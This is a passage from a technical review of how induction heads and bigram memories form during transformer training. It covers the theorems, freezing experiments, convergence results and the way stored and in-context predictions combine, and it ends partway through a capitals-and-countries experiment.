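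The order matters because of the factors α and α′. If W_O^2 is zero, α is zero and neither attention matrix has a gradient. If W_K^2 is zero, α′ is zero and W_K^1 has no gradient. The scores after single steps are very small, so the construction needs large step sizes to make attention sharp.

### Freezing layers during training

To test this order, Bietti and colleagues trained the three matrices without W_F, using five random triggers per sequence and character statistics from Shakespeare. They computed the loss only on outputs that the context determines. In different runs, they froze different matrices until iteration 300, about 39 million tokens into training.

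A memory recall probe tracks each matrix by measuring the share of intended pairs for which the matrix ranks the correct partner first. For W_O^2, for example, the probe takes the vector W_V^2 w_E(k) for each token k and checks whether W_O^2 gives k the highest score. Because the probe tests each matrix separately, a matrix can have perfect recall while the model still predicts badly.

When W_O^2 trained alone, it learned the correct associations under nearly uniform attention, but in-context accuracy stayed low. When W_O^2 was frozen, the two attention matrices learned nothing until it was unfrozen. After W_O^2 had learned its pairs, the attention matrices could learn theirs, and accuracy became almost perfect.

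The order of the two attention matrices was less strict. W_K^2 was easier to learn with W_K^1 frozen than W_K^1 was with W_K^2 frozen, as the theorem suggests, but training both together worked better still. Bietti and colleagues suggest that each may improve the learning signal for the other. The strict three-step sequence is therefore a simplification, since the experiment supports the claim that W_O^2 has to come first but shows only a preference for W_K^2 before W_K^1.

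### How much the theorem's assumptions matter

Two of the assumptions, a single trigger and a loss only at its second occurrence, seem to matter little. The freezing experiment used five triggers and all their later occurrences. Bietti and colleagues note that the proof extends easily to later occurrences, because the loss is then a weighted sum of terms like the one they analyze.

The assumption of uniform distributions matters more, because real frequencies affect which stored pairs become strong, though not the type of pair stored. In the experiments, triggers were drawn by letter frequency, and the trained W_K^2 had weaker associations for capital letters, which are rarely triggers. The associations in W_O^2 were about equally strong, as expected when outputs are drawn uniformly.

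The theorem also assumes infinite data, so that chance differences between sequences average out. Bietti and colleagues tested this assumption for W_O^2 by computing its first update from limited samples. A few batches of 8,192 tokens were enough to extract a useful signal, and higher dimensions made this easier. They did not run the same test for the two attention matrices, whose signals are weaker.

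Kawata and colleagues prove a finite-sample result for their one-layer model. Their algorithm takes one step on the value matrix, which plays the role of W_O^2, and then one on the key-query matrix. For a fixed number of triggers and fixed sequence lengths, the proof requires a number of sequences that grows roughly as N⁵ for the value matrix and N³ for the key-query matrix, though training may need far fewer. The result does not cover W_K^1, which has no counterpart in that model.

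The most important omission is W_F. Bietti and colleagues justify it by arguing that W_F learns the global statistics quickly, which leaves the trigger tokens as the main source of avoidable error. This argument agrees with their experiments but is not part of the proof. At each of the three steps, the proof takes the model's predicted probabilities to be about 1/N. A trained W_F would replace them with bigram probabilities, which would change the gradients that the attention matrices receive. The theorem's π_b is also uniform, so its sequences contain no informative bigram statistics for W_F to store. The theorem therefore shows how an induction head can form, but not how it competes with the bigram memory.

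### Architectures closer to standard transformers

Bietti and colleagues also trained every parameter of a two-layer model, including the embeddings. This model had layer normalization, which rescales the vectors entering each block, and a ReLU feed-forward network instead of the linear W_F. Its loss, in-context accuracy and recall probes developed much as they did in the simplified model.

There are theoretical reasons to expect this. Standard attention uses the product of separately learned query and key matrices, which often have low rank. Bietti and colleagues show that one gradient-like update to each factor of such a product can store the same pairs as a single matrix. Layer normalization has little effect on the first step, when a random matrix's output is nearly orthogonal to every output embedding. Later it removes the part of an update that points in the direction of the current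 output, so the association for a pair that is already stored stops getting stronger. This may reduce the advantage of frequent tokens.

With four heads per layer, one first-layer head accounted for most of the attention to the previous token, while several second-layer heads shared the induction behavior, so the associative memories can be spread over several matrices. Probing or ablating a single second-layer head would then underestimate how much the model copies from context.

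### Training all three parts at once

The three-step proof doesn't show whether the same order appears when all matrices train together. Muşat and colleagues analyze this case in a simpler task. The model sees n item-label pairs, then one of the items again, and has to produce that item's label. Items and labels are random vectors, so the model has no fixed associations to memorize. Each of the two attention layers merges its key and query matrices into one and appends its output to the existing vectors instead of adding it, which keeps the signals separate.

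If the weights start at zero and the data distribution has no preferred direction, symmetry confines training to 19 dimensions. This means that 19 numbers describe all 28D² of the model's weights throughout training, where D is the dimension of the vectors. In the experiments, only three of these numbers became large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, like W_K^1, another matches the query item to that earlier item, like W_K^2, and the third outputs the retrieved label, like W_O^2. When Muşat and colleagues trained only these three, the head formed in almost the same way, and slightly faster.

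For this three-parameter version, they prove how long each parameter takes to reach 1/2. The proof assumes orthonormal inputs, a squared loss, continuous gradient descent, and a query that always refers to the last pair. The output parameter reaches 1/2 first, in time proportional to the number of pairs, n. The trigger-matching parameter follows, then the previous-token parameter, both in time of order n². Learning the whole induction head therefore takes time of order n², so doubling the number of pairs makes training take about four times as long.

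The reason is similar to that in Theorem 3. Under uniform attention, the correct label's share of the average is proportional to 1/n, so the output parameter's gradient is of order 1/n. The matching parameter's gradient is of order 1/n² because it depends on both this diluted average and the first layer's equally diluted record. Once both parameters have been learned, the previous-token parameter gets a strong gradient and grows quickly. W_O^2, W_K^2 and W_K^1 can therefore be learned in that order without a schedule that imposes it. But the quadratic time is a result for this particular model and doesn't account for any delay or help from a bigram memory.

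In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) extend the low-dimensional description to a wider class of tasks, including matches on several preceding tokens and chains of several lookups. They prove that training stays within a small subspace if it starts there. In experiments, training from other starting points moved toward the subspace. When several circuits could solve the same task, the initial weights determined which one formed, with sharp boundaries between the outcomes.

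A bound on training time leaves open whether the head appears suddenly. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) study the previous-token step alone, using a single attention layer trained to output the preceding token. Softmax attention switched abruptly from averaging the context to copying the previous token at about 300 training sequences. Linear attention, which omits the softmax, developed the copying pattern gradually. They found the abrupt change both in their theory and in ordinary training with the Adam optimizer. However, this change occurs as the amount of data increases, rather than over training time. The layer also receives the correct previous token as its target, whereas W_K^1 in a full induction head gets its signal only through the second layer.

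### Where gradient descent ends up

Theorem 3 describes the first training step on each matrix. In *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning*, Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang (2025) show that long training does not always end at the clean memory. They study one layer of linear attention whose input at each position is E(current token) + Ẽ(previous token), with all these vectors orthonormal. They fix the value and output matrices at ideal values and train only the key-query matrix W.

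Their counterexample has one trigger and two possible outputs, and the token before the final trigger is always the same. In letters, the trigger could be t, the outputs m and z, and the token before the final t always n. The clean memory would be W* = E(t) Ẽ(t)^T, which links the current t to positions preceded by t. Instead, gradient descent from zero approaches the direction of

A = (E(t) + Ẽ(n)) (E(m) + E(z) + 2Ẽ(t))^T

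When flattened into vectors, A and W* have a cosine similarity of 2/√12, or about 0.58; a value of 1 would mean they point in the same direction. The paper's Theorem 3.4 therefore rules out convergence in direction to W* in this case, even though the loss approaches zero.

The extra terms help on the training data. The answer's position can be recognized by the t before it and by the m or z it contains, and the final position by its t and by the n before it. A uses all these features. It gives the answer's position a score of 6 with a norm of √12, while W* gives it a score of 1 with a norm of 1. When the two matrices are scaled to the same norm, the score from A is 1.7 times as high.

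An output unseen in training loses only part of this score. If k follows t at test time, A gives k's position a score of 4, so the head still attends there, but less strongly. By the same calculation, with r possible outputs in training, an unseen output keeps r/(r + 1) of the usual score, so a greater variety of outputs makes the drop smaller. In Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang's experiments, unseen outputs caused more trouble than this calculation suggests. With five triggers and four outputs, a model in which only W was trained freely solved the training task but failed on unseen outputs. One possible reason is that the model had learned not to attend to those tokens, because they had appeared in training only as irrelevant context.

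The counterexample does not contradict Theorem 3, because the proof excludes the extra terms in advance. When W_K^2 learns, the proof uses only the first layer's records as keys, so the output token cannot influence the match. The proof also removes the previous-token record from the query. The models in the experiments have neither restriction, and the recall probe would not detect such terms. For the input Ẽ(t), A ranks E(t) first, as W* does, so A would have perfect recall despite the cosine of 0.58.

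## Why the bigram statistics are learned before the induction head

The three-step theorem leaves out the bigram memory, so it can't show which mechanism a model learns first when both train together. Bietti and colleagues tested this by training W_F, W_O^2, W_K^2 and W_K^1 jointly, with 128-dimensional embeddings and a loss on every token. Each batch contained 512 newly generated sequences of 256 tokens. They scored each batch before training on it, so a model could not do well by memorizing sequences.

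The loss at non-trigger tokens and the divergence between W_F's predictions and π_b both fell quickly in the early iterations. In-context accuracy, measured from each trigger's second occurrence, took longer to rise and improved only mildly at first, even though the recall probe for W_O^2 improved quickly. W_O^2, one part of the induction head, therefore forms about as early as the bigram memory. The complete head forms later because it also needs accurate attention, and Bietti and colleagues attribute the delay to slower learning of the two attention matrices.

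The induction head is learned later even though it can lower the loss after a fixed trigger more than bigram statistics can. With uniformly drawn outputs, no bigram table can bring the average loss there below ln 65, or 4.17, the loss of a uniform guess. A perfect induction head would bring it close to zero from the trigger's second occurrence onward. But gradient descent follows only the slope of the loss at the current weights, and at the start of training that slope is much steeper for bigrams.

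### Why the early gradients favor bigrams

W_F has direct access to the current token because the residual stream carries that token's embedding past both attention layers. If W_F received only this embedding, its loss would be convex, and Lemma 1 would explain how it comes to match the bigram probabilities. In the full model, W_F also receives the outputs of the attention layers. Bietti and colleagues expect these outputs to matter little early in training but do not prove it for joint training. The measured drop in divergence supports their expectation.

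Attention starts nearly uniform because random initial vectors are nearly orthogonal. The second layer's output is therefore mostly noise for a single prediction, but over many sequences it contains enough signal to train W_O^2.

The head also needs several matrices to work together. The three-step theorem shows that the attention matrices have no gradient until W_O^2 has learned something, and the freezing experiment confirmed this dependence. Im and colleagues prove a related result for attention-only transformers that train all their matrices at once on natural text. After s steps of size η from a very small initialization, the leading terms are:

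- output matrix: sη times the bigram statistics
- value matrices: s(s − 1)/2 · η² times a product of bigram and longer-range co-occurrence statistics
- attention matrices: a factor of order s⁴η⁴ times a more complex combination of the same statistics

The powers of η differ because the gradients of some matrices contain other matrices as factors. The gradient of the value matrices contains the output matrix, which is of order η, so a step of size η makes the value matrices of order η². The gradient of the attention matrices contains both the output and value matrices, so it is of order η³, and a step makes the attention matrices of order η⁴. After five steps with η = 0.005, the numerical factors for the output, value and attention matrices are 0.025, 0.00025 and about 0.00000002. These factors multiply statistics that also differ in size, so their ratios are not exactly the ratios of the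 weights.

For a three-layer model and sequences of 200 tokens, the theorem covers only about five steps at this learning rate. The leading term for attention also describes broad associations between words rather than an induction head. The result explains why attention starts slowly, but not how long a complete induction head takes to form.

### How long the delay lasts

*How Transformers Get Rich* (Wang et al., 2024) calculates the delay for a simpler task, using a model with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. The tokens are random numbers, and the model has to produce two outputs. The first copies the number two places before the current one, a fixed rule that uses only the last three tokens. The second is the output of an induction head. In the target, the first output has *a* times the weight of the second.

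They prove that the model removes 99% of the error on the fixed rule while at least 99% of the error on the induction output remains. A plateau follows, then a sudden improvement. For long sequences and small initial weights, the length of the plateau is proportional to

(1 + a)² L log(1/σ) / w²

where L is the sequence length, σ the initial size of the weights, and w a measure of how sharply the target matches tokens. Doubling the sequence length doubles the plateau, and raising a from 1 to 3 makes it four times as long.

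Wang and colleagues identify two causes. First, the match score contains the product of a query weight and a key weight. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so both grow exponentially from their initial value σ, which takes time proportional to log(1/σ). The fixed rule depends on a positional weight that has no such slow start. Second, the induction output initially accounts for much less of the loss, especially in long sequences.

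The first cause cannot explain the delay in the simplified model of Bietti and colleagues, because the query matrices there are fixed. The attention matrices in that model are still learned only after W_O^2. In the proof by Wang and colleagues, the first layer finishes training before the second starts, so the plateau excludes the time needed to learn the previous-token step. This may be why the plateau grows linearly with sequence length, while the time to learn the whole head grows quadratically in the model of Muşat and colleagues, where both layers start with diluted averages.

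### A task with a generic token

In the original trigger task, the bigram memory and the induction head mostly serve different tokens. Chen and colleagues designed a noisy version, in which both have something to predict after the same trigger. The vocabulary has N ordinary tokens and one generic token τ, which plays the role of "the" after "to". There is one fixed trigger q, and each sequence has its own output ȳ, drawn uniformly from the ordinary tokens. After each q,

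- the next token is ȳ with probability 1 − α
- the next token is τ with probability α

All other tokens follow π_b. Every sequence ends with the trigger q, and the loss counts only the prediction of the next token. For example, if q is t and the output is m, the sequence "w a t m e n t τ a t" continues with m or τ. The pair "t m" holds only in this sequence, but "t τ" occurs in every sequence, so it is a global association.

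Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with nonlinear feed-forward layers on this task, using α = 0.5 and the 65 characters of Shakespeare as ordinary tokens. Within about five steps, the model predicted τ nearly all the time. This is the best single guess for a model that cannot yet use the context, since τ has a probability of 50%, compared with 0.8% for each ordinary token. The induction head formed more slowly, and the model settled into predicting τ about half the time. Removing the second feed-forward layer from the trained model left it predicting ȳ almost exclusively, which indicates this layer had stored the association between q and τ.

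### Why the feed-forward layer learns the generic token

To explain this division, Chen and colleagues analyze one layer of attention alongside a linear feed-forward matrix W_F. The input already includes the previous token, all embeddings are orthonormal, and ordinary text is uniformly random. The value matrix W_V, the attention matrix W_QK and W_F all start at zero. Because W_V is zero, W_QK has no gradient at the first step.

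Theorem 1 gives the margin of τ after one step on M training sequences, meaning the logit of τ minus the largest other logit. Up to constants in the error terms, the two layers contribute

feed-forward: η_f α ± η_f √(log N / M)

attention: η_v α/N ± η_v [√((1/(TN) + 1/N²) log N / M) + log N / M]

where η_f and η_v are the step sizes for W_F and W_V, and T is the sequence length. The formula for attention assumes that τ makes up only a small part of the sequence.

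The factor 1/N comes from averaging. The input to W_F at the last position always contains the trigger at full strength, and τ comes next in a fraction α of the examples. W_V receives an average over all positions, in which any particular token has a weight of only about 1/N, so each of W_V's links to τ gets a gradient of about α/N.

Chen and colleagues conclude that gradient noise is a key reason for the division of labor. The number of sequences needed grows only logarithmically with N for W_F but is of order N for W_V, which also needs a step size N times larger. In their experiments, however, gradient size probably mattered more than noise. With N = 65, T = 256, α = 0.5 and batches of 512, the variances in the proof imply typical random errors of about 4% of the signal for W_F and 5% for a link in W_V, while the signals themselves differ by a factor of 65. The order-N requirement comes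 from the last error term, which covers the worst case.

Noise matters more when the vocabulary is much larger than the sequence length. By the same formulas, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, sequences of length 2,000 and α = 0.5, the relative error for W_V would be about seven times that for W_F.

### Why attention learns the true output

Theorem 2 assumes unlimited data and describes the first useful step on W_QK, after W_F has learned to predict τ. After this step, positions that follow a trigger have higher attention scores than all other positions, by at least order 1/N³. Among the positions that follow a trigger, those with an ordinary token score higher than those with τ, by at least order 1/N⁴. The head thus starts to favor the pair "q ȳ" over the pair "q τ".

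In a related calculation, Chen and colleagues estimate that while attention is still nearly uniform, the largest updates are of order 1 for W_F, 1/N for W_V and 1/N² for W_QK. With N = 65 ordinary tokens and equal step sizes, this suggests a ratio of roughly 4,000 to 65 to 1, which supports the order of learning seen in the joint-training experiment.

In this calculation, attention moves away from τ because τ appears less often than each ordinary token in uniformly random text, by a factor of α. As a result, W_V links τ to the prediction of τ more weakly than it links ordinary tokens to that prediction. While the model still underestimates the probability of τ, the gradient shifts attention toward the tokens with stronger links and away from τ. Chen and colleagues note that the result would reverse if τ were more common than the other tokens. The proof therefore does not cover the case that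 motivated it, English text, where generic words such as "the" are among the most common.

The experiments use Shakespeare's letter frequencies instead of uniform ones and still show the expected attention pattern, so the behavior may be more general than the available proof. A model trained with τ from the start attended mainly to ȳ after earlier triggers. A model first trained without τ attended to every token that followed a trigger, then learned to exclude τ once it appeared in the training data.

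### Convergence with a finite training set

Theorems 1 and 2 cover only the beginning of training. Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang analyze training to the end, but restrict what each matrix can store. In the version without τ, they switch off the feed-forward layer, fix the value matrix, and give the attention matrix one adjustable strength for each trigger. They prove that the loss then falls exponentially with the number of steps. The proof uses linear attention and a gradient rescaled to length one at each step.

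In the noisy version with one trigger, they set

W = λ E(q) (Ẽ(q) − E(τ))^T

F = E(τ) (γ E(q) + Ẽ(q))^T

W is the attention matrix, F is the feed-forward matrix, and E and Ẽ are the embeddings of the current and previous tokens. W gives a score of λ to each position where an ordinary token follows q. If τ follows q, the two terms cancel, so the score is zero. F can predict only τ.

Suppose the correct pair "q y" occurs C times in the sequence. The logits are then λC for y, λC + γ for τ, and zero for all other tokens. As λ grows, the other tokens' probabilities go to zero, while the odds of τ against y stay at e^γ. Setting γ = log(α/(1 − α)) gives the correct odds, α/(1 − α).

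This works because F receives the attention output as well as the current token. The term Ẽ(q) raises the logit of τ by as much as the head raises the logit of y. If F received only the current token, the logit of τ would be fixed, and the logit of y would overtake it as λ grew. In the experiments, six of the 13 model variants failed to reach the lowest possible loss on the noisy task. In five of these, including the softmax model that Chen and colleagues analyze, F did not receive the attention output.

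The training procedure estimates α from the share of the M training sequences that end in τ, calculates γ from it and then trains only λ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss after t steps of size η exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most

(log(2/δ)/2M) / (min(α, 1 − α) − √(log(2/δ)/2M)) + (N − 1)e^(−ηt)

The first term comes from estimating α from a finite sample, and the second shrinks with training. For 2,048 sequences, α = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the first term is about 0.002, while the lowest possible loss is 0.69.

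Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang also prove that, after enough steps, the attention output alone ranks y first and the feed-forward output alone ranks τ first. If α is below 0.5, γ is negative, so F ranks τ first only once λC exceeds −γ. For α = 0.2, this takes about 1.4/η steps, apart from a small correction for sampling error.

The parameterization builds in much of this result. F cannot store an ordinary output, W can only detect q and exclude τ, and the procedure sets γ before λ starts to grow. The proof therefore shows that, within this family of models, the division is optimal and training can reach it. It doesn't show that unrestricted gradient descent would reach the same division or learn τ first.

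### What slows the induction head

Bietti and colleagues also varied the triggers in the joint-training experiment, with outputs drawn uniformly. Three changes slowed in-context learning:

| Change | Matrix held responsible | Suggested reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer triggers per sequence | W_O^2 | The data contain fewer output tokens to learn from |
| Only rare fixed triggers | W_O^2 | The data contain fewer output tokens to learn from |
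| Random instead of fixed triggers | The attention matrices | W_K^2 has to store many more possible triggers |

The first two changes affect W_O^2 because it learns only from predictions after triggers. If such predictions made up 5% of a batch, each of the 65 possible outputs would be the correct one about 100 times per batch. Halving the number of triggers would roughly halve that count. With random triggers, W_K^2 needs a separate association for every character that might become a trigger, and each character is a trigger in only some of the sequences.

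Bietti and colleagues present these attributions as hypotheses based on how quickly the recall probes rose in each setting, and did not test them by freezing matrices. The W_K^2 comparison is uneven because, with fixed triggers, the probe checks only those few characters, which is an easier test. The "rare" triggers were the sixth to tenth most common of 65 characters, so the experiment did not test truly rare ones.

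In the runs without W_F, the previous-token matrix W_K^1 also learned unevenly: it learned the associations for the first 64 positions much faster than those for later ones. A trigger usually first appears early in a sequence, and finding that occurrence is enough to predict correctly, so later positions contribute less to the gradient.

The bigram memory may also slow the learning of the induction head. When Bietti and colleagues drew outputs from π_b instead of uniformly, the probes for W_O^2 and W_K^2 rose less, though the model learned W_K^1 about equally well. The probes may have risen less because W_F already predicted many of these outputs, which left smaller errors for training the head. But outputs drawn from π_b are also less varied, which could have the same effect, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

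Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that induction heads in models trained on natural text also depend strongly on how often bigrams repeat within the context and how reliable the repetition is. An approximate boundary in these two quantities separated data that produced induction heads from data that did not. Fewer or rarer triggers make repetition less frequent. Batch size and context size alone were enough to predict when the heads would form, regardless of model size.

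### Whether the order can change

An induction head can form without a bigram memory. In the freezing experiment, which left out W_F, the head still became almost perfect. The model therefore usually learns the bigram statistics first because it learns them faster.

Chen and colleagues in effect reversed the order by first training a model without τ, so that it had a working induction head, and then introducing τ with α = 0.5. After only about five steps, the model again predicted τ nearly all the time, before settling to about half the time. A new global association can therefore form quickly and temporarily dominate the predictions even when the induction head is already in place.

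Changing the weight of tokens in the loss can also affect when induction heads form. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes earlier work in which such changes could accelerate, delay or prevent their formation in a language model with 3 million parameters. The paper's own method excludes tokens from the loss so that copying no longer helps, and it suppresses induction throughout training in models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. Feed-forward capacity affects how models learn global bigrams. When Chen and colleagues moved parameters from feed-forward to attention layers while keeping the total fixed, models had a higher loss on global bigrams after 100 steps.

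Changing the architecture to supply part of the circuit can shorten the delay. Olsson and colleagues modified the attention keys so that each could include information from the preceding position, which makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), one-layer models with this change gained an in-context ability they otherwise never developed, and deeper models developed it earlier.

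*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a dedicated copying component to the model's output. On repeated random sequences of length 128, the rest of the network had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. The added component had taken over much of the copying, but this comparison of trained models doesn't show whether copying also began before the models had learned their bigram statistics.

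## What the model predicts when stored and in-context information disagree

After the sequence "w a t m e n t", a model trained with random triggers has two main candidates for the next letter. The bigram memory raises the logit of h, the usual successor of t, and the induction head raises the logit of m, which followed t earlier in the sequence. Both mechanisms add to the residual stream at the last position, so each candidate's logit is the sum of a stored part and an in-context part.

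### Adding the two predictions

Wang and Sato calculate both parts for a two-layer transformer whose matrices have the ideal form. They multiply each matrix of the induction head by a strength: τ_1 for W_K^1, τ_2 for W_K^2 and τ_3 for W_O^2. Their Proposition 3 covers a sequence that ends in token q when τ_1 and τ_2 are large.

A large τ_1 makes first-layer attention sharp, so the final q matches the positions that follow an earlier q. A large τ_2 takes almost all attention away from the other positions. The matching positions have equal scores, so they share the attention equally. Let f(v) be the number of times v has followed q, and n the total number of earlier successors of q. The head then adds

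τ_3 Σ_v (f(v)/n) w_U(v)

to the residual stream. The ideal W_F adds Σ_v log π_b(v|q) w_U(v). The logit of v is therefore

ξ_v ≈ log π_b(v|q) + τ_3 f(v)/n

The one exception is a sequence that starts with q. Position 1 then records its own token, so the formula counts an extra case of q following q.

The softmax turns this sum into a product:

p(v) ∝ π_b(v|q) exp(τ_3 f(v)/n)

The context thus multiplies each stored probability by a factor that depends on the share f(v)/n. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) shows that a two-layer attention-only transformer can instead output these shares directly as probabilities when the task requires it to infer the bigram probabilities from each sequence. If m has followed t twice and k once, the shares give odds of 2 to 1 for m. In Wang and Sato's formula with τ_3 = 6, the context multiplies the stored odds of m against k by e², or about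 7.4.

The formula doesn't depend on where the earlier pairs occurred, or on how many there were if the shares stay the same, so a single "t m" raises the logit of m as much as ten of them.

Position matters when attention is weak. If all three strengths are 1 in the example sequence, first-layer attention is so diffuse that the head adds only 0.19 to the logit of m, less than the 0.30 it adds to the logit of t, which occurs twice. Wang and Sato also compare two tokens with the same stored probability that each followed q once, at positions t_1 and t_2. With strengths of 1, the later token gets the higher logit only if t_2 − t_1 is less than (t_1 + e − 1)/e. For t_1 = 10, this means it can come at most four positions later.

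### How strong the head has to be

Suppose π_b(h|t) is 0.4, π_b(m|t) is 0.001, and m is the only earlier successor of t. The logits are −0.92 for h and −6.91 + τ_3 for m, so m has the higher logit only if τ_3 exceeds ln(0.4/0.001) = ln 400, or about 6.0. If π_b(m|t) is 0.000001 instead, τ_3 must exceed about 12.9. Each tenfold drop in m's stored probability raises the threshold by 2.3.

Just above the threshold, the model's prediction is still far from certain. With π_b(m|t) = 0.001 and τ_3 = 6, m and h each have a probability of about 29%, and all other letters share the remaining 43%. The probability of m reaches 99% when τ_3 is about 11.5.

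The threshold also rises when the context is mixed. Writing s for a token's share of the earlier successors, m beats h if

τ_3 (s_m − s_h) > ln(π_b(h|t)/π_b(m|t))

If m has followed t twice and h once, the shares differ by only 1/3, so the threshold rises from 6 to 18.

Corollary 1 of Wang and Sato uses the same formula to narrow the possible predictions. If only v_1 and v_2 have followed q, the model must predict v_1, v_2 or the token with the highest stored probability among the others. The head adds nothing to those other tokens, so they keep their order from the bigram memory. In the example, only m has followed t, so the model can predict only m or h.

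For pairs that never occur under π_b, the threshold depends on ε, the small probability that Wang and Sato substitute for zero. Their appendix instead sets the stored logit of these pairs to 0, which would rank them above every seen pair, because the logarithm of any probability below 1 is negative. Using ε avoids this problem.

Training with random triggers would also put a floor under the bigram probabilities, as ε does. If t is a trigger in 5% of sequences and outputs are uniform over 65 letters, every letter follows t at least 0.05/65, or about 0.08%, of the time. A bigram memory that matched these averages would keep the threshold near 6, even for pairs that π_b rules out. Thresholds as high as 12.9 require much rarer pairs, which are common when the vocabulary is large.

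### Whether stored statistics only suppress tokens

Wang and Sato conclude that global knowledge "never promotes the output of any specific token" and only suppresses inappropriate predictions, because log π_b is never positive. This is true of the logits in their construction, but not of the probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. For example, adding 7 to every stored logit after t would change the values for h and m from −0.92 and −6.91 to 6.08 and 0.09, making both positive without changing any prediction.

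With τ_3 = 6 and a vocabulary of 65 letters, the formula without W_F gives m a probability of 86% and h 0.2%. Adding the stored statistics in W_F brings both to about 29%. Only differences between logits affect the predictions, so the sign of a single stored logit has no meaning by itself. This matters for experiments that remove feed-forward layers, because removal can take away support for a common token as well as a penalty on a rare one.

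### What an ideal predictor would do

When triggers are random, whether the model should copy m depends on how likely t is to be a trigger in this sequence. The calculation below, which is not from Bietti and colleagues or Wang and Sato, extends the odds for a single earlier pair to repeated pairs. It ignores the weak evidence from the rest of the sequence.

Suppose token q has occurred m times, each time followed by o. If q is a trigger, the procedure drew o once, with probability π_o(o), and every repetition was certain. If q is not a trigger, each occurrence of o was a separate draw with probability π_b(o|q). The odds that q is a trigger are therefore

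R = prior odds × π_o(o) / π_b(o|q)^m

The ideal predictor then gives o the probability (R + π_b(o|q))/(R + 1). Compared with the stored statistics alone, this raises the logit of o relative to every other token by

ln(1 + R/π_b(o|q))

which is the value that τ_3 would need in Wang and Sato's formula. For prior odds of 0.05 and uniform outputs over 65 letters, the results are:

| π_b(o\|q) | Earlier pairs (m) | Odds that q is a trigger | Ideal probability of o | Ideal τ_3 |
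|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.77 | 44% | 6.6 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 769 | 99.9% | 13.6 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.0019 | 40% | 0.005 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 0.0048 | 40% | 0.012 |

After one rare pair, q is still slightly more likely to be an ordinary token than a trigger. The best guess for the next token is still o, because the usual successor, with π_b = 0.4, now has a probability of only 23%. A second rare pair makes it nearly certain that q is a trigger. Two common pairs provide almost no evidence, and q becomes more likely than not to be a trigger only after eight in a row.

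No single value of τ_3 fits all four rows. A value of 6.6 is right for one rare pair, but it would raise the probability of a common successor from 40% to 99.8% after a single occurrence. It also wouldn't account for the additional evidence from a second rare pair, because the formula uses shares rather than counts.

Relying on stored bigrams is therefore often correct during training. Suppose the likeliest alternative has a stored probability of 40% and has not yet followed q in the context. At the second occurrence of q, the ideal predictor copies a rarer successor only if its stored probability is below about 0.2%. At the third occurrence, the threshold is about 5%.

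In-context accuracy counts only actual triggers, so even the ideal predictor would score below 100%. This may partly explain why Bietti and colleagues' models scored lower with random triggers than with fixed ones.

The same caution causes errors when the distributions change. If triggers are much more common at test time than in training, a predictor that keeps the old prior odds will copy too rarely. A change in outputs can have an even larger effect. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) distinguishes a memorizing predictor, whose prior covers only the tasks seen in training, from a generalizing predictor, whose prior covers the whole distribution those tasks came from. In the trigger task, if z was never an output in training, a memorizing predictor has π_o(z) = 0, so it would never infer that q is a trigger, however often z followed it. Measured accuracy on new outputs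 shows how far trained models share this weakness.

Research on related tasks suggests that trained transformers can come close to ideal predictions. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds that transformers trained on sequences from bigram models are well described by four algorithms, all forms of the Bayes-optimal predictor. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) tested predictions at a token's first occurrence, when the model can use only what followed other tokens. Where this information was useful, eight-layer transformers came within 0.015 bits of the ideal predictor. In one setting, a predictor based on token counts alone was 0.211 bits worse than ideal. But these tasks had no triggers, and an eight-layer network can compute more than the simplified two-layer model.

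### What trained two-layer models do

In Bietti and colleagues' models with random triggers, the induction head was active on every repeated token, so a copied token often competed with the stored statistics. They report that the model often predicted the copied token, but tended to follow the global bigrams when that token was already among their top predictions. This agrees with the ideal calculation, but they give no measurements of this behavior, so we can't tell how close the model's probabilities were to the ideal ones.

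Fixed triggers remove the conflict because, as Bietti and colleagues note, W_F can omit the trigger tokens from its table, so that only the head determines the prediction after them. With τ_3 = 6, this raises the copied letter's probability from 29% to 86%. When outputs are uniform, training should produce this omission without any special mechanism, because the letters after a fixed trigger are equally likely on average, and equal logits are equivalent to no stored preference.

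With random triggers, the model needs a rule that depends on the combination of trigger and copied token, which a linear W_F cannot provide. For example, W_F can reduce copying of e in general, but it cannot limit that reduction to the letters that e usually follows. Attention scores can depend on the combination because they multiply the query by the key. W_K^2 could in principle store negative scores between t and its usual successors, so the head would attend less to h than to m after a t. The models of Chen and colleagues learned something similar when they stopped attending to the generic token τ.

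In a run with three random triggers per sequence and uniform outputs, Bietti and colleagues observed that W_F drifted slightly away from π_b late in training, while the recall of W_O^2 fell slightly. They suggest that the head's output may have helped W_F distinguish triggers from other repeated tokens.

The architecture allows such a change because the head's output reaches the logits both directly and through W_F. Its total effect is (I + W_F) W_O^2, where I is the identity matrix, so training can move part of the copying from one matrix to the other without changing the predictions. The recall probe for W_O^2 ignores the path through W_F, and the test of W_F feeds it only the current token's embedding. Either score can therefore get worse without the whole model predicting worse. If a score does get worse late in training, a clean bigram table plus a copying term may describe the model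 less accurately at that stage.

### Capitals with two different countries

Wang and Sato tested their formula on a two-layer transformer trained on pairs of capitals and countries from the Google Analogy Dataset, such as Tokyo and Japan. To make the stored statistics less certain, they gave each capital ten false countries, each appearing 1% to 10% as often as the true one. The true country therefore had a stored probability between 50% and 91%. Each training sequence also had five random triggers, whose outputs could be any word in the vocabulary. The model had 2 million parameters and trained for 100,000 steps.

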